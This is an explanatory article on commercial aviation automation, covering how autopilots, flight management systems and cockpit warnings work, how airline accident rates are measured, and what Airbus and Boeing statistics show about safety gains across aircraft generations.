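# Automation and safety in commercial aviation: what autopilots improved, where gains levelled off, and how automation-related accidents happen

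## What does flight automation do, and how is airline safety measured?

Flight automation is the equipment that steers an aircraft, or sets its engine power, without a pilot working the controls continuously. CASA's *Safety behaviours* (2019), a training booklet from Australia's aviation regulator, defines it as any guidance or control system that can alter the aircraft's flight path or its energy state (its combined height and speed). On a modern airliner, these systems do most of the flying between the first minutes after takeoff and the last minutes before landing.

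Airlines have adopted automation in stages since the first jetliners of the 1950s, and flying has become far safer over the same period. Passenger and cargo jets made about 35 million flights in 2025, four of which ended in a fatal accident, according to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*. Some accidents still begin when a crew misreads what the automatic systems are doing. How much automation has contributed to the safety gain, and to the remaining accidents, depends on what each system does and how one counts accidents.

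### One flight, layer by layer

At the gate, the crew enters the route into the flight management system (FMS), a computer that stores the plan and uses it to calculate where to turn, how fast to fly and when to start descending. The FMS sends steering and speed targets to other equipment rather than moving the control surfaces itself. *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), written for manufacturers by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), assigns planning the path to the FMS and flying it to the flight guidance system, which consists of the flight director, the autopilot and the autothrottle.

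The pilot normally flies the takeoff by hand, guided by the flight director. It computes how far to pitch the nose up or down and how far to bank, and shows this on the attitude display, usually as a pair of bars. The pilot follows the guidance by keeping the aircraft symbol on the bars. During the climb, the pilot switches on the autopilot, which follows the same commands using servos, the actuators that move the controls. Because the display looks much the same in both cases, pilots can lose track of whether the autopilot is following the commands or they need to do it themselves. FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter for pilots of light aircraft, lists this as a common error.

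The autothrottle (Airbus calls it autothrust) controls engine power. It can hold either a chosen thrust or a chosen speed, depending on how the autopilot is using the aircraft's pitch. In a climb, the engines often run at a fixed power while the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose. In level cruise, the autopilot uses pitch to hold the height, so the autothrottle must hold the speed. The FAA's guidance to airlines, *Flightpath Management* (2022), calls these speed-on-pitch and speed-on-thrust and recommends that airlines train pilots to tell them apart.

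Near the destination, the autopilot can lock on to radio beams from the airport that mark the runway's centreline and the correct angle of descent. A pilot then usually switches the autopilot off and lands by hand. US rules require a quick-disconnect control for the autopilot on each pilot's control wheel, or its equivalent, and one for the autothrottle on the thrust levers.

Newer aircraft types also use fly-by-wire, in which computers turn the pilot's inputs into electrical commands to the control surfaces. Older aircraft use cables and hydraulics. Fly-by-wire operates whether or not the autopilot is on, and it makes envelope protection possible. These functions stop or resist a command that would stall, overspeed, overbank or overload the aircraft. (A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift.) If a pilot pulls the sidestick of an Airbus A320 fully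 back when all systems are working, the computers limit the wing's angle to the air so that it doesn't stall. On a Boeing 777, the control column becomes harder to pull, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can override the protection.

Other equipment only warns the crew. The terrain warning system (GPWS, and in its later form TAWS) alerts them that the aircraft is about to fly into the ground. The collision avoidance system, TCAS, issues instructions to climb or descend away from another aircraft. CASA stresses that both work only if the pilots respond. A fall in collisions with terrain may therefore be due much more to cockpit electronics like these than to autopilots.

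Even a simple warning can change how people fly. Regulators required altitude alerters on airliners in the early 1970s because crews were flying through their assigned altitudes too often. Deviations fell, but some pilots stopped watching the altimeter and listened for the chime instead, so when they missed the chime, they had no other check against an error. Specialists call this primary-secondary task inversion, according to the FAA handbook.

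### How the autopilot holds a height

Nearly every function above uses a feedback loop, and altitude hold is the easiest to follow. Suppose the target is 35,000 feet and rising air has lifted the aircraft to 35,040.

1. A sensor measures the outside air pressure, and a computer converts it to a height of 35,040 feet.
2. The computer subtracts the measured height from the target. The error is −40 feet.
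3. The computer turns the error into a pitch command.
4. The servo moves the elevator on the tail, the nose drops slightly and the aircraft sinks. The loop starts again from the new height, many times a second.

A simple rule for step 3 is

pitch change = *a* × error − *b* × climb rate

where *a* and *b* are constants that the designers choose. With made-up values of 0.02 degrees per foot for *a* and 0.001 degrees per foot-per-minute for *b*, an aircraft level at 35,040 feet gets a command of −0.8 degrees. The climb-rate term is there to prevent overshoot. By the time the aircraft is down to 35,010 feet and sinking at 300 feet per minute, the error calls for −0.2 degrees and the sink rate for +0.3. The sum is +0.1, so the nose is already coming up before the aircraft reaches its target. Real control laws have more terms than this, but they work on the same principle.

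That rule does not include speed. If a pilot levels off from a descent and leaves the engines at low power, altitude hold will maintain height by steadily raising the nose while the aircraft slows. The FAA handbook warns that this ends in a stall. Most light aircraft have no autothrottle, so the pilot has to add power. An airliner's autothrottle runs a second loop that measures speed and adjusts power to maintain it, provided the autothrottle is switched on and following a rule that holds speed.

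### Modes

A mode is the rule that an autopilot or autothrottle is following at a given moment, such as holding an altitude, climbing at a set rate or flying a heading. Pilots select modes with buttons and set the targets with knobs on a panel below the windscreen. Each mode does only its own task. In heading mode, for instance, the aircraft stays on the selected heading indefinitely, regardless of the route the crew has loaded into the FMS.

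A mode can be engaged, meaning it is controlling the aircraft, or armed, meaning it will take over when some condition is met. The flight mode annunciator, a strip of abbreviations at the top of the main display, shows both engaged and armed modes, often in different colours. Pilots can't rely on the position of a knob or their memory of pressing a button to know which mode is active, because the press may not have registered or the mode may have changed since. The FAA therefore advises them to check the annunciator after every selection and again after any distraction.

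Autopilot modes can change without any action from the pilots, by design. For example, a crew might be climbing to 10,000 feet in vertical speed mode, with altitude hold armed. As the aircraft nears 10,000 feet, the system leaves vertical speed mode, passes through a short capture phase that rounds off the climb, and engages altitude hold. Pilots therefore no longer have to remember to level off. But on many systems, a pilot who changes a setting during the few seconds of capture cancels it, and the aircraft climbs through its assigned altitude. Altitude deviations are among the mishaps that pilots most often report to NASA's confidential reporting system.

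According to the FAA, digital systems with many functions replaced simple, dedicated ones and brought more modes and more automatic changes between them. This can lead to mode confusion, in which the crew believes the automation is in one mode while it is in another, or misunderstands what the current mode does. *Guidance Material for Mode Awareness and Energy State* (2023), from Thailand's regulator, CAAT, lists the usual results as a departure from the intended path and a mismanaged energy state, which in practice means the aircraft is too fast, too slow, too high or too low.

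### The two pilots

An airliner has two pilots with different jobs. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path. The pilot monitoring watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations, and steps in if the pilot flying does not correct them. The captain and first officer can each take either role, and they say so aloud when they swap so both know who has control.

Under FAA guidance, the pilot flying is always flying the aircraft, either by hand or through the automation, and should hand over control before turning to anything distracting. On an approach, the pilot monitoring might call out that the aircraft is slightly above the correct descent path. If two such calls get no response, the pilot monitoring should announce a takeover and abandon the landing. Both pilots therefore spend most of a flight checking automation that nearly always works correctly.

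### From the gyroscope to the A320

The Sperry company built the first autopilot in 1912, nine years after the Wright brothers' first flight. It could hold an aircraft straight and level on a set heading. It used a gyroscope, a spinning wheel that keeps its orientation while the aircraft tilts around it. The angle between the wheel and the airframe is the error signal in the loop described above. Lawrence Sperry demonstrated this kind of stabilizer at an air safety competition near Paris on 18 June 1914. According to HistoryNet, his was the only one of the 57 aircraft in the competition with a gyroscopic stabilizer.

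For half a century, autopilots mainly relieved tired pilots in cruise. In the 1960s engineers extended them to landing, and automatic landing entered airline service, mainly so that aircraft could land in fog. Cockpits also grew more crowded, and by the mid-1970s the average airliner had more than 100 instruments and controls. Glass cockpits reduced the crowding by replacing the dials with a few electronic screens that combine their readings. CASA dates their arrival in airliners to the mid-1970s, and Airbus to the early 1980s. The later date fits better because the Boeing 767 and the Airbus A310, two of the first airliners built around such screens, entered service in 1982 and 1983. The A320 followed in 1988 with fly-by-wire and envelope protection.

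Airbus sorts jets into four generations along these lines.

| Generation | From | What it brought | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | Comet, Boeing 707, DC-8 |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilot and autothrottle | Boeing 727, DC-9, early 747s, A300 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, FMS, terrain warning | Boeing 757 and 767, 737 Classic to MAX, MD-11 |
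| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire with envelope protection | A320 family, A330, A350, Boeing 777 and 787 |

The generations classify aircraft by level of technology and are a poor guide to age. The 737 MAX, for example, entered service in 2017 but counts as generation 3. Airbus drew up the scheme and published the comparison, and its aircraft made 79% of all generation 4 flights in 2025. Comparing generation 4 with generation 3 therefore means, to a fair extent, comparing Airbus aircraft with other makers' aircraft. Accident rates do fall from generation to generation, but the reasons are open to argument.

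### Counting accidents

Three measures of airline safety are in common use. Deaths per boarding is the number of passengers killed divided by the number who boarded, which estimates a traveller's chance of dying on a flight. The fatal accident rate is the number of accidents with at least one death per million departures. The hull loss rate is the number of accidents that destroy the aircraft or damage it beyond economic repair, also per million departures.

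The fatal accident rate and deaths per boarding can differ widely, as the accidents of 2025 show. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists three fatal accidents for that year. A regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 64 people on the jet and three on the helicopter. A cargo 747 left the runway in Hong Kong and killed two people in a ground vehicle. A cargo MD-11 lost an engine on takeoff from Louisville, and 14 people died, 11 of them on the ground. All three count equally in the fatal accident rate, but only the first adds to deaths per boarding, because the other two killed no passengers. The accident rate is usually the better measure for studying automation, because a crew misreading an automation mode is the same failure however many people are aboard.

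Neither manufacturer's 2025 figures include Air India Flight 171, which crashed after takeoff that June and killed 260 people, 241 of them on board. Investigators had not settled the cause when the reports came out, and both manufacturers leave out accidents without a classification. Including the crash would raise the year's fatal accident rate in Airbus's report from 0.09 to 0.11 per million flights, and the number of deaths on board in Boeing's from 67 to 308.

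Hull losses are more common than fatal accidents (Boeing counts 81 against 31 for 2016 to 2025), so their rate fluctuates less. But the rate is biased against older generations of aircraft, regardless of how safe they are. Aircraft lose value as they age, so damage that an airline would repair on a new jet becomes a write-off on an old one.

Airline safety is measured per departure rather than per mile because most fatal accidents happen near takeoff or landing. In Boeing's figures for a 90-minute flight, cruise takes up 57% of the time and accounts for 10% of fatal accidents. Final approach and landing take up 4% and account for 48%; takeoff and initial climb take up 2% and account for 22%. A ten-hour flight has one takeoff and one landing, just like a one-hour flight. If two airlines each had one fatal accident in ten million departures, but one flew 500 miles at a time and the other 5,000,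 the second would look ten times safer per mile. Average flights have also been getting longer, so a rate per mile would improve even if every takeoff and landing stayed as risky as before.

Single-year accident rates are misleading because the counts are so small. Airbus's fatal accident rate fell by a quarter, from 0.12 per million flights in 2024 to 0.09 in 2025, but this was the difference between four accidents and three. If the true average is three a year and accidents are independent, the Poisson formula gives the chance of exactly *k* accidents in a year as 3^*k* *e*^−3 / *k*!. There is then a 5% chance of a year with none and about an 8% chance of a year with six or more, with no change in the underlying safety. For this reason Airbus uses ten-year moving averages, although a real change then takes ten years to show in full.

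Boeing and Airbus also use slightly different rules, so their figures should not be combined in a single trend. Boeing counts jets above 60,000 pounds, except Soviet- and Chinese-built types, while Airbus counts Western-built jets with more than 40 seats, plus the Chinese C919 and the Russian Superjet. Both exclude propeller airliners, sabotage and military action. Airbus's written definition of a fatal accident also includes serious injuries, although its total of three for 2025 matches Boeing's count of accidents with deaths.

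Investigators sort accidents by type, and three types often come up in discussions of automation. In controlled flight into terrain (CFIT), an airworthy aircraft under its crew's control hits ground, water or an obstacle. Loss of control in flight (LOC-I) covers stalls and other cases in which the crew can no longer control the aircraft in the air. In a runway excursion, the aircraft runs off the end or side of the runway. Of the 31 fatal accidents in Boeing's latest ten years, six were losses of control, six were in a group that combines excursions with other bad runway contacts, and one was CFIT. None of Boeing's seventeen categories is for automation. A crew that loses track of which mode the automation is in may have any of these three types of accident, but the published tables will record only the result, such as a stall or an overrun.

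## Which accidents have automation and cockpit warnings reduced?

Cockpit technology has reduced controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) the most, and has probably also reduced loss of control in flight (LOC-I) a good deal. Much of the reduction in CFIT came from warnings, which leave the flying to the pilots. Most of this equipment only informs the crew, though people often call all of it automation.

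| Equipment | Accident it acts on | Controls or informs? |
|---|---|---|
| Map display | CFIT | Informs: shows the aircraft's position along its route |
| Flight management system (FMS) | CFIT | Steers, through the autopilot, when the crew connects the two |
| Terrain warning (GPWS, TAWS) | CFIT | Informs |
| Envelope protection | LOC-I | Controls: limits or resists what the pilot commands |
| Landing-distance alerts | Runway overruns | Mostly inform; some versions can also apply the brakes |
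| Collision avoidance (TCAS) | Mid-air collisions | Informs; on some Airbus types the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre |

### Flying into the ground

Crews who flew a working aircraft into terrain usually didn't know how close the ground was, often because of cloud or darkness. Scheduled airlines had about 1.5 of these accidents per million departures in the 1960s and 0.15 by 2015, according to *Don Bateman*, Flight Safety Australia's tribute to the engineer who developed the ground proximity warning system (GPWS).

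*Terrain Avoidance Technology What Lies Ahead* (Aviation Today, 2006) describes Bateman's early device as a radio altimeter joined to a recorded voice. The altimeter measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, and the voice warns the crew when that height is shrinking too fast. The US required ground proximity warning systems (GPWS) on large airliners from 1974. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, set a similar standard for larger aircraft built after 1 July 1979, according to Uniting Aviation's *Aviation Safety*.

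Because the altimeter points downward, the warning can come very late. Suppose an aircraft is flying level at 400 feet per second (about 240 knots), 1,000 feet above a plain, towards a ridge that rises one foot for every two feet forward. The altimeter reads 1,000 feet until the aircraft is over the slope. The aircraft's height above the ground then falls by 200 feet per second, and it hits the slope five seconds later.

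The later terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) compares the aircraft's position and projected path with a stored map of the terrain. In the same example, it could alert the crew one minute before impact, when the aircraft was still four nautical miles from the ridge. According to the FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000), the rule that made TAWS compulsory in the US, the system also gives this protection when the aircraft is set up for landing.

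Two crashes in the 1990s help separate the effects of warnings and automation. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. The aircraft had electronic displays, an FMS and a GPWS. The crew had picked the wrong radio beacon from the FMS database, one with the same name as the beacon they wanted, and the GPWS warning came too late for them to clear the ridge. In 1992 an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg after its crew confused two ways of setting a descent, which made the aircraft descend much more steeply than they intended. The A320 had the most advanced flight controls of any airliner then in service, but their envelope protection was designed to prevent stalls and overspeeds, not a steady descent into a mountain. This aircraft had no GPWS, and the International Federation of Airworthiness cites the crash as a reminder that many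 aircraft still lacked one. In Aviation Today's view, TAWS would have saved both flights.

Better evidence comes from comparing aircraft with and without the equipment. After Cali, the FAA commissioned two studies from the Volpe Center, the US transport department's research centre. Volpe's analysts reviewed CFIT accidents from 1985 to 1995 and concluded that TAWS could have prevented 95 to 100% of them. This retrospective judgement assumes that the crews would have responded. But the results in service were almost as good. The FAA's Potter (2006) reported in *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* that no US-registered aircraft with TAWS had ever had a CFIT accident. About a year later, AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, found the same for equipped aircraft worldwide, while aircraft without TAWS continued to have CFIT accidents.

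Equipped and unequipped aircraft were flying in the same years, so a general improvement in aviation can't explain that difference. Geography might explain some of it, because airlines in North America and Western Europe adopted TAWS most widely and already had lower accident rates. Other things were also changing besides the equipment. In 1992 the Flight Safety Foundation had set up a task force of more than 150 people from airlines, manufacturers and other bodies to halve CFIT accidents in five years.

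The perfect record did not last. In 2010 the crew of an Airblue A321 flew into a hillside near Islamabad after 21 warnings in the last 70 seconds. Northeastern University's *Planes Still Fall* also reports that IATA, the airlines' trade association, found no sign that the warning systems had malfunctioned in the CFIT accidents of 2005 to 2014, and attributed the problem to poor responses by pilots. Airlines now have pilots rehearse the response in simulators so that it becomes automatic.

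A rough calculation also suggests that the equipment reduced CFIT accidents. According to Airbus, the share of flights on aircraft with both an FMS and TAWS rose from 68% to 99% over 20 years, while the fatal CFIT rate fell by 94%. If only aircraft without the equipment had these accidents, at a constant rate per flight, cutting their share of flights from 32% to 1% would reduce the overall rate by 97%, which is close to the actual decline. But Airbus counts the FMS and TAWS together, so its figures can't separate the effect of better navigation from that of better warnings. The Cali and Strasbourg crashes suggest that the warnings account for a large part of the decline.

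### Losing control

A pilot who is startled by a descending aircraft may pull the nose up, which can cause a stall if the wing is already near its stalling angle. On an Airbus, envelope protection prevents this. It also caps the bank at 67 degrees and limits the load on the airframe. Unlike a terrain warning, which needs a pilot to act on it, envelope protection can work even when nobody on board has noticed the danger. But it needs good sensor data. Air France 447, an A330, stalled and crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the computers turned off the stall protection.

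According to Airbus, the lifetime rate of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight (LOC-I) is 91% lower for generation 4 aircraft (fly-by-wire with envelope protection) than for generation 3 (electronic displays and a flight management system). In the ten years to 2025, generation 3 had 0.06 such accidents per million flights and generation 4 had none.

Luck is unlikely to explain why generation 4 jets had no fatal losses of control in the last decade. They have made 293 million flights since 1988, about 21 million of them in 2025, so they must have made well over 100 million in the last decade. At generation 3's rate, we would expect six fatal losses of control in 100 million flights, and the Poisson probability of seeing none would be *e*^−6, or about 1 in 400.

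Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation* calls the 293 million flights a "strong statistical basis" for the benefit of envelope protection. The flights are strong evidence that the two groups of aircraft differ, but much weaker evidence of why, because a large sample does not remove other differences between the groups. The figure of exactly zero also depends on the period chosen, since Air France 447 counts in the lifetime figure but happened too early for the ten-year one.

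### Overruns and collisions

Airbus reports that the lifetime rate of fatal runway excursions is 60% lower for generation 4 aircraft than for generation 3. Most overruns happen because the aircraft arrives with too much energy. The distance it needs to stop is *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is its speed at touchdown and *a* its deceleration. At 140 knots (72 metres per second) and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, that is about 1,300 metres. An extra 14 knots makes it about 1,570. So an aircraft landing 10% faster needs 21% more runway to stop, plus any runway the pilot uses up by touching down late.

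Airbus's Runway Overrun Prevention System (ROPS) makes this kind of calculation continuously during the approach and alerts the crew if the aircraft won't stop in the runway available. However, it can't account for much of the 60%. Airbus first fitted such equipment in 2007, and ROPS is now on 18% of the world fleet. Even if all those aircraft belong to generation 4, which makes 59% of all flights, ROPS covers only about 30% of that generation's flights. A perfect system would then prevent at most 30% of the generation's overruns today, and a smaller share over the generation's lifetime. ROPS also does little for an aircraft that veers off the side of the runway.

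Some of the difference may come from the runways the aircraft use. *Airbus A32x vs Boeing 737 Safety Occurrences* (Wild, 2024) compared ICAO's 2008–2019 records, including minor incidents, for the two best-selling airliner families. The 737 had 32% more runway excursions than expected if both families had the same mix of events, and the A320 family had 36% fewer. Wild suggests that the airports each family uses may be the reason, but the study did not test this.

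There is less evidence on mid-air collisions. TCAS exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will pass. If two aircraft on converging paths both carry it, the units coordinate their instructions so that one crew climbs and the other descends. Boeing counts one fatal mid-air collision in the ten years to 2025, the one near Washington. It happened at about 300 feet, which is too low for TCAS to give climb or descend instructions. The rarity of collisions is consistent with TCAS working, but air traffic controllers also keep aircraft apart, and the two effects can't be separated using a count of one. The manoeuvres also carry a small risk. Boeing's list for 2025 includes two flights on which someone was seriously injured when the crew followed a TCAS instruction in cruise.

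### The gap between the generations

Across all types of accident, Airbus gives fatal accident rates over the last ten years of 0.14 per million flights for generation 3 jets and 0.04 for generation 4. Airlines made 35.2 million flights in 2025. At generation 3's rate, the expected number of fatal accidents would be about 4.9 (35.2 × 0.14), compared with about 1.4 at generation 4's rate (35.2 × 0.04). The same calculation for the actual mix of jets gives about 2.8, close to the three that Airbus counted. Replacing every remaining older jet would therefore prevent roughly one and a half fatal accidents a year, provided that the technology is what makes the newer jets safer.

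These ten-year rates are a better guide than Airbus's best-known percentages, which are falls of 91% in loss of control, 60% in excursions, and 87% in CFIT from generation 2 (more elaborate autopilots) to generation 3. The percentages compare averages over the whole period from 1958 to 2025, so they also compare different eras. Generation 2 jets did much of their flying before modern crew training and TAWS. The generations also don't separate jets with TAWS from jets without it. Generation 3 dates from 1980, twenty years before the FAA's TAWS rule, which applied to both old and new aircraft and had a final deadline of March 2005. A generation 3 jet might have flown for fifteen years without TAWS, and a generation 2 jet might have had it added late in life.

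Using the same ten years for both generations removes the difference in era, but not differences in the age of the aircraft, who flies them and where. One way to look for the effect of these is to set aside the accidents that the technology is best placed to prevent. Loss of control and CFIT together account for about 0.07 of generation 3's 0.14, and none of generation 4's 0.04. That leaves 0.07 against 0.04 for everything else, including fires, engine failures and collisions on the ground. The remainder also includes runway excursions, and the figures are rough because there were so few accidents. Still, generation 4 seems to do better even at avoiding accidents that envelope protection can't affect, which suggests that its aircraft are newer, better maintained or better operated.

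For example, all three fatal accidents of 2025 involved generation 3 aircraft, which were 20, 32 and 34 years old. These accidents raise generation 3's accident rate, but envelope protection would not have prevented the MD-11's engine from separating from its wing or the army helicopter from entering the regional jet's path.

Hull-loss rates also vary by region. In Boeing's figures for 2016 to 2025, operators from North and Central America and the Caribbean had 0.19 hull losses per million departures. Operators from Western and Central Africa had 11.63, about sixty times as many, although that rate is based on six hull losses in roughly half a million departures. Older jets often pass to cargo companies and to airlines in poorer countries, so differences in accident rates between generations of jets partly reflect who operates them.

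Boeing's table of accidents by aircraft type shows large differences within a single generation in the lifetime rate of hull losses with deaths. Within generation 3, the rate runs from zero for the Boeing 717 to 1.89 per million departures for the Airbus A310. The 737 models of the 1980s have a rate of 0.27, while their successor, the 737 Next Generation, has a rate of 0.08, which is 70% lower. That fall is about as large as the one between generations 3 and 4, even though Airbus puts both sets of 737s in generation 3 and neither has full envelope protection. Newer equipment, TAWS, better training and a younger fleet could all have contributed.

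Two other possible distortions are small. Airbus places the 737 MAX in generation 3, so that generation's rate includes the two MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which an automatic function acted on false sensor data. The placement is reasonable, since the MAX lacks full envelope protection. Generation 3 made 14.3 million flights in 2025. If it made that many every year for ten years, the two crashes would contribute about 0.014 per million flights to its rate of 0.14. If both crashes were moved to generation 4, that generation's rate would still be less than half of generation 3's. Airbus also leaves out the crash of Air India 171, a Boeing 787, which belongs to generation 4. Including it would add less than 0.01 to that generation's rate.

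As the maker of most generation 4 aircraft, Airbus also has a commercial interest in the result. This gives no reason to doubt the counts, which come largely from official reports. Airbus's claims that a technology "helped reduce" a rate are less certain, because the statistics show only that the technology and the lower rate came together. In the same report, Airbus credits regulation, training and safety culture with a notable part of the improvement.

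### The A320 and the 737

A fairer test would compare aircraft of similar size, age and use, only one of which has envelope protection. The closest pair is the A320 family before the re-engined A320neo and the 737 Next Generation, both single-aisle jets that fly short and medium routes worldwide. The A320's protections prevent a stall, whereas the 737 only shakes the control column as a warning, and the pilot can keep pulling back.

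Their records are nearly the same. The table below combines Boeing's latest figures with those in its *2016 Statistical Summary* (2017). Figures in brackets are for hull losses with deaths.

| | To the end of 2016 | To the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 737 Next Generation: hull losses | 15 (7) | 23 (11) |
| 737 Next Generation: per million departures | 0.19 (0.09) | 0.16 (0.08) |
| Older A320 family: hull losses | 25 (12) | 32 (14) |
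| Older A320 family: per million departures | 0.23 (0.11) | 0.17 (0.07) |

In 2016 the 737 had a slightly better safety record. By 2025 the A320 family had the lower rate for hull losses with deaths, and the 737 had the lower rate for all hull losses. These are lifetime rates, which put the A320 at a disadvantage because it entered service nine years before the 737 Next Generation and had several of its crashes when airlines were still new to it. Since 2016 the A320 family has added two hull losses with deaths and the 737 Next Generation four, although the A320 family flew more. Even this comparison is sensitive to how crashes are classified. One of the two A320 losses was EgyptAir 804, which crashed in 2016, but Boeing added it to its count only recently, after investigators' findings led to a new classification.

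The A320 family and the 737 have similar rates of fatal hull losses, but there have been too few of these accidents to show whether envelope protection reduces the rate. Loss of control makes up 0.06 of generation 3's fatal rate of 0.14, or 43%. If envelope protection prevents 91% of those accidents and does nothing else, the total should fall by about 39%. Dividing hull losses by rates gives about 190 million departures for the A320 family and 143 million for the 737. The ratio of their fatal hull-loss rates is then (14/190) ÷ (11/143), or 0.96. With only 25 accidents in total, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.4 to 2.1, which is consistent with both a 39% reduction and no difference.

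Comparing types of accident should be more informative than comparing totals, because envelope protection should reduce the share of A320 accidents that involve loss of control. Wild compared the mix of accidents in the A320 and 737 families and found no significant difference. If the true mixes were identical, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large 29% of the time. But Wild's 737 group includes every model since the 1960s, and most of the accidents in the data killed nobody, so hard landings and turbulence injuries could easily hide a difference in a rare and deadly category.

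Wild also found that the A320 family's accident rates fell faster than the 737's between 2006 and 2020. The rates, from Boeing's annual tables, are lifetime averages, which fall quickly when a type's traffic grows fast, even if its current risk stays the same. A320 traffic grew much faster than 737 traffic in those years, so the faster fall is weak evidence that the A320's safety was improving faster.

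The case for envelope protection therefore rests mainly on how it works and on the lower number of loss-of-control accidents in generation 4 aircraft. The overall records of the A320 and the 737 are compatible with a large benefit or with none. Even if the A320's true rate is 40% lower, it would take around 60 fatal hull losses across the two types, rather than 25, to distinguish the difference from chance.

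## Have the safety gains levelled off?

People who say that the gains from automation have levelled off may mean that the accident rate for all airline flying has stopped falling, that autopilots can't make flying any safer, or that automation now causes as many accidents as it prevents. The overall accident rate stopped falling twice, in the US in the 1980s and 1990s and worldwide for some years after 2003, but it fell again both times. Basic autopilots can probably add little more safety. Nobody has shown that automation causes as many accidents as it prevents, and the evidence leans against it.

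### Fifty years of deaths per boarding

Arnold Barnett, a professor at MIT, has tracked the risk of dying on a flight back to 1968. He and Jan Reig Torra extended the series to 2022 in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024). The middle column of the table below comes from MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, and the last column gives the same risk as a rate.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding | Deaths per 100 million boardings |
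|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | 286 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 133 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 77 |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 37 |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 13 |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 7 |

The risk fell by about 7% a year, which halves it roughly every ten years. The last improvement in the table, a factor of 1.7, looks small because the final period is short. Its midpoint is only seven and a half years after the previous period's, and a fall of 7% a year over that time gives the same factor.

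Barnett's series covers deliberate attacks as well as accidents. It can show whether flying kept getting safer, but not how much automation contributed, because it does not identify causes. Barnett suggests that collision avoidance systems, training and the work of regulators and investigators all helped, but he has not tested this. In MIT News' *Study: Commercial air travel is safer than ever*, an article on an earlier version of the series, he said he would welcome research into the reasons.

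A steady percentage fall in risk looks like a plateau on an ordinary chart. If the risk falls by 7% a year, each year removes 7% of whatever is left, so the drops shrink along with the risk. The first step in the table removes 152 deaths per 100 million boardings and the last removes about 5. On a chart 10 centimetres tall, the last three points would sit 13, 4 and 3 millimetres above the axis. The line would appear to drop steeply and then flatten, even though the risk fell by 80% between the first and last of those three points. On a logarithmic chart, where every halving takes up the same height, the points lie close to a straight line, which would level out only if there were a real plateau.

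In absolute terms, though, the gains per flight have become small. Nearly 90% of the reduction in the death rate since the 1970s had happened by 1998–2007. The later gains still matter because many more people now fly. Airlines carried about 5 billion passengers in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*. That many boardings would mean about 1,850 deaths a year at the 1998–2007 rate, compared with about 365 at the 2018–2022 rate.

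### The American plateau

Worldwide averages over ten years can hide a flat stretch in one country. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security, chaired by Vice President Al Gore, concluded in its *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) that the US accident rate had dropped dramatically between 1950 and 1970 but had since been "low, but flat". It put the fatal accident rate at 0.3 per million departures. Clinton Oster, Kurt Zorn and John Strong likewise wrote in *Improving Air Safety* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2001) that the rate for jet airlines had levelled out in the 1980s and 1990s.

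Bad luck alone probably doesn't explain this. In *Aviation Safety* (2000), the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, counted 85 fatal accidents in US commercial aviation from 1988 to 1997. Chance typically moves a count of that size up or down by about 9 (the square root of 85), so it is very unlikely to have hidden a halving of the risk.

Electronic displays and flight management systems spread during those years, so the plateau is the best evidence that more automation did not bring more safety. This evidence is limited because airlines replace aircraft slowly, and many American flights in the 1990s still used jets with older cockpits. The accident total also includes accidents that no cockpit equipment could prevent. Oster and his co-authors found that accidents caused by ground crews, such as a catering truck hitting an aircraft, became more frequent between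 1989 and 1997.

In *Pilot error in air carrier mishaps*, Baker, Qiang and colleagues (2008) reviewed the investigation reports on 558 US airline mishaps from 1983 to 2002. The overall rate barely changed, but the share of mishaps involving pilot error fell from 42% to 25%. If the total stayed level, mishaps without pilot error must have become almost 30% more common (from 58 in every hundred to 75). Safer flying by pilots may therefore have been offset by something else getting worse.

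Oster and his co-authors found instead that pilot error started more accidents per flight in the 1990s than it had in the previous decade, and suspected that airlines were hiring too fast. They classified each accident by the event that started it, so if an engine failed and the pilot then mishandled the aircraft, they counted an equipment failure. Baker and colleagues looked at whether pilot error played any part. The two studies also cover different periods, so their findings don't strictly conflict, but neither establishes whether the new cockpits helped.

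The plateau ended. The FAA and Canada's transport department studied 1,036 accidents to large passenger aircraft between 1968 and 2007 and found that the accident rate fell markedly over the whole period, both worldwide and for the US and Canada combined.

### What restarted the fall

From July 1994 to January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people, according to AeroSafety World (2007). Traffic was growing, so even a constant accident rate meant more crashes each year. Boeing projected that by 2015 an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week. The Gore Commission called for the US fatal accident rate to fall by 80% within ten years.

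Later in 1997, government agencies, manufacturers, airlines and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to meet that target. Membership was voluntary, and CAST worked through one type of accident at a time:

1. A team of analysts took detailed accident reports (ten of them for controlled flight into terrain) and wrote out each accident as a sequence of events.
2. For each problem in the sequence, they listed actions that might have prevented the accident and scored how effective each would be. They listed 106 for flight into terrain and, later, 292 for loss of control.
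3. A second team dropped the actions that were too expensive, too slow or otherwise impractical, and merged the best of the rest into a few projects.
4. A permanent group estimated how much of the risk in past accidents each project would remove, so that CAST could compare the benefit with the cost.

By October 2007 CAST had completed 40 of its 65 projects. Some dealt directly with automation, including better autopilot design, envelope protection for new aircraft and training in the use of automatic systems, and others with procedures, maintenance or air traffic control.

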